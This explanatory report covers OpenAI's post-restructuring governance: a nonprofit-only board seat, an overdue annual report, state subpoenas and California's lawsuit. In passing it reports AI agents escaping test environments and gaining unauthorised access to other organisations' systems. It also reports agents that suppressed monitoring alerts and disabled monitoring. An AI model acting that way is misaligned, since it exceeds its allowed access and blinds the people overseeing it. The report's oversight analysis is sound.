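The September report also lists the lack of a second nonprofit-only director as a warning sign. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to fill the seat, and the two directors it appointed in July had joined both boards. On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to its own board.

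The *OpenAI Report Card* judged that Christiano's appointment met the term, although California's memorandum, read literally, called for a "current" director to leave the PBC's board. A new director who has never served on that board fulfills the purpose at least as well. Christiano's background also meets Whitmer's hope for a director who understood AI safety.

The *Report Card* nevertheless dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum and closer to a public relations move, made during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. OpenAI may well have had that motive, but the appointment's effect matters more. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, now have no duties to the PBC. The other nine still have to serve both organisations, and at least four of them would have to join Christiano and Kolter to remove a PBC director. The two can, however, put awkward questions to the rest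 of the board and insist that it record the answers.

### The missing annual report

The only other term that Not for Private Gain left "to be determined" was the annual report on the PBC's progress toward the mission. The group listed eight topics that it wanted OpenAI to cover, and they match the gaps in what outsiders knew:

| Topic | What was public in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | No definition, and no text of the SSC's contractual approval right |
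| When the SSC has used its authority | Two formal delays, without the models or the reasons |
| What resources the SSC receives | No figures and no known dedicated staff |
| How the SSC learns of safety incidents | Nothing on what it knew before the July attack |
| How directors manage duties to two organisations | Nothing on specific conflicts, or on whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers |
| How OpenAI would apply the stop-and-assist commitment | The Charter is online, without an explanation of how it would work |
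| Whether a stock market listing would affect the nonprofit's control | Plans for a listing in 2027 or sooner, without confirmation that the SSC's rights would survive it |
| How the PBC's board decides who is independent | No list of independent directors or committee members |

OpenAI could answer some of these questions by publishing documents it already has. The SSC's contract would show what the committee can block, and the nonprofit's September 2024 resolution would show what it is supposed to review. The group also wanted to know whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the company announced in February 2026. The answer would help show whether OpenAI treats military uses as a safety matter or as ordinary business.

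The agreements call for a public report at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a report by early December 2026, so it appears to be late if the first year began at closing. All eight questions therefore still lack the official answer the group had hoped for. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, since a company can only describe a full year after it ends. A long delay would be a clearer breach than any the group alleged in September, because anyone can see that a public report is missing without access to OpenAI's records.

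The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* says every public benefit corporation must issue an annual public report. OpenAI's duty to do so comes from its restructuring agreements, not Delaware's statute, so it is up to Bonta and Jennings to insist on it.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Both attorneys general turned their attention back to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, but so did many other officials, and their inquiries are easy to confuse:

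| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | New York, one of 42 states in a joint inquiry | Subpoena | Advertising, user data, and treatment of minors and older people |
| August | Alabama | Subpoena | The Hugging Face incident |
| 30 September | California | Subpoena | Cybersecurity incidents and risks |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Demand for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents, privacy and safeguards |
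| Reported 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena | The Hugging Face incident |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it |

The joint inquiry began before the July attack and concerns ChatGPT users. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that New York had asked for records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and handles their health data. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would cooperate. At least eight states have since sued over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuits depend on the nonprofit's purpose or the restructuring. *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported an inquiry closer to the subject of the SSC's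 work, but Alabama has no agreement with OpenAI to enforce.

California does, and so far Bonta has publicly relied on other law. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served its subpoena at the end of the month. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* dates the subpoena announcement to 1 October. In it, the office described the subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and said that developers could be "held legally accountable" for attacks by their models. It did not mention the October 2025 memorandum. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News for *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the company looked forward to providing information. He said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its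 findings.

Delaware's legal basis is less clear. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported the subpoena a year after Jennings had let the restructuring proceed. She could be enforcing consumer protection law, as other states are, or acting for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and an inquiry into the hack would fit either role. What the SSC's members knew in June would be central to an inquiry into the nonprofit's duties but a minor point in a consumer case.

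Bonta sued OpenAI nearly seven weeks after serving his subpoena. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. The case is based on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta's office wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and impose penalties, and the Associated Press reported that it also wants the company to give up profits from the practices.

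The complaint's introduction blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but it does not cite the restructuring agreements. In October 2025 the California Attorney General said the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". If his lawyers could prove that the directors chose growth over safety, they would also have strong evidence that the directors breached the mission-only rule. They may have left the rule out because it would require proof of what the directors were thinking, while a nuisance claim requires proof of danger to the public. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among the lawyers named on the complaint, so the case may also have come from a different part of the office.

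Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the PBC. He is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalty it had to pay would come out of them. A court could avoid this by making the PBC pay, since the company ran the tests. Suing the Foundation also lets a judge give orders directly to the body that controls the company.

OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This is partly true, as Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not for Private Gain acknowledged those incidents but judged OpenAI's the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. Pusateri also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong and would keep sharing information with Bonta's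 office.

The state disputes the claim of transparency. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number does not show how serious the episodes were, and Bonta's lawyers complain that OpenAI refused to give details of all of them. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported the office's view that the full extent of the problem remained unknown without answers to its "detailed questions". No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an office with subpoena power and a right to regular meetings has struggled to get facts that the letter's authors were trying to piece together from news reports.

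Even OpenAI's managers may lack some of the facts. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The SSC relies on reports from the company's staff and systems, so if monitoring fails, the committee can get wrong information even if everyone at OpenAI is honest.

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its work from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. If the assessors can publish their findings, the public could get a much better view of whether the safeguards work. However, they will be assessing the technology, while the terms OpenAI agreed with the two states mostly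 concern its directors. Someone would have to read the boards' own records to learn whether those directors ignored revenue when they decided on safety, or what the SSC knew in June. The attorneys general can demand those records, but the assessors have no evident right to see them.
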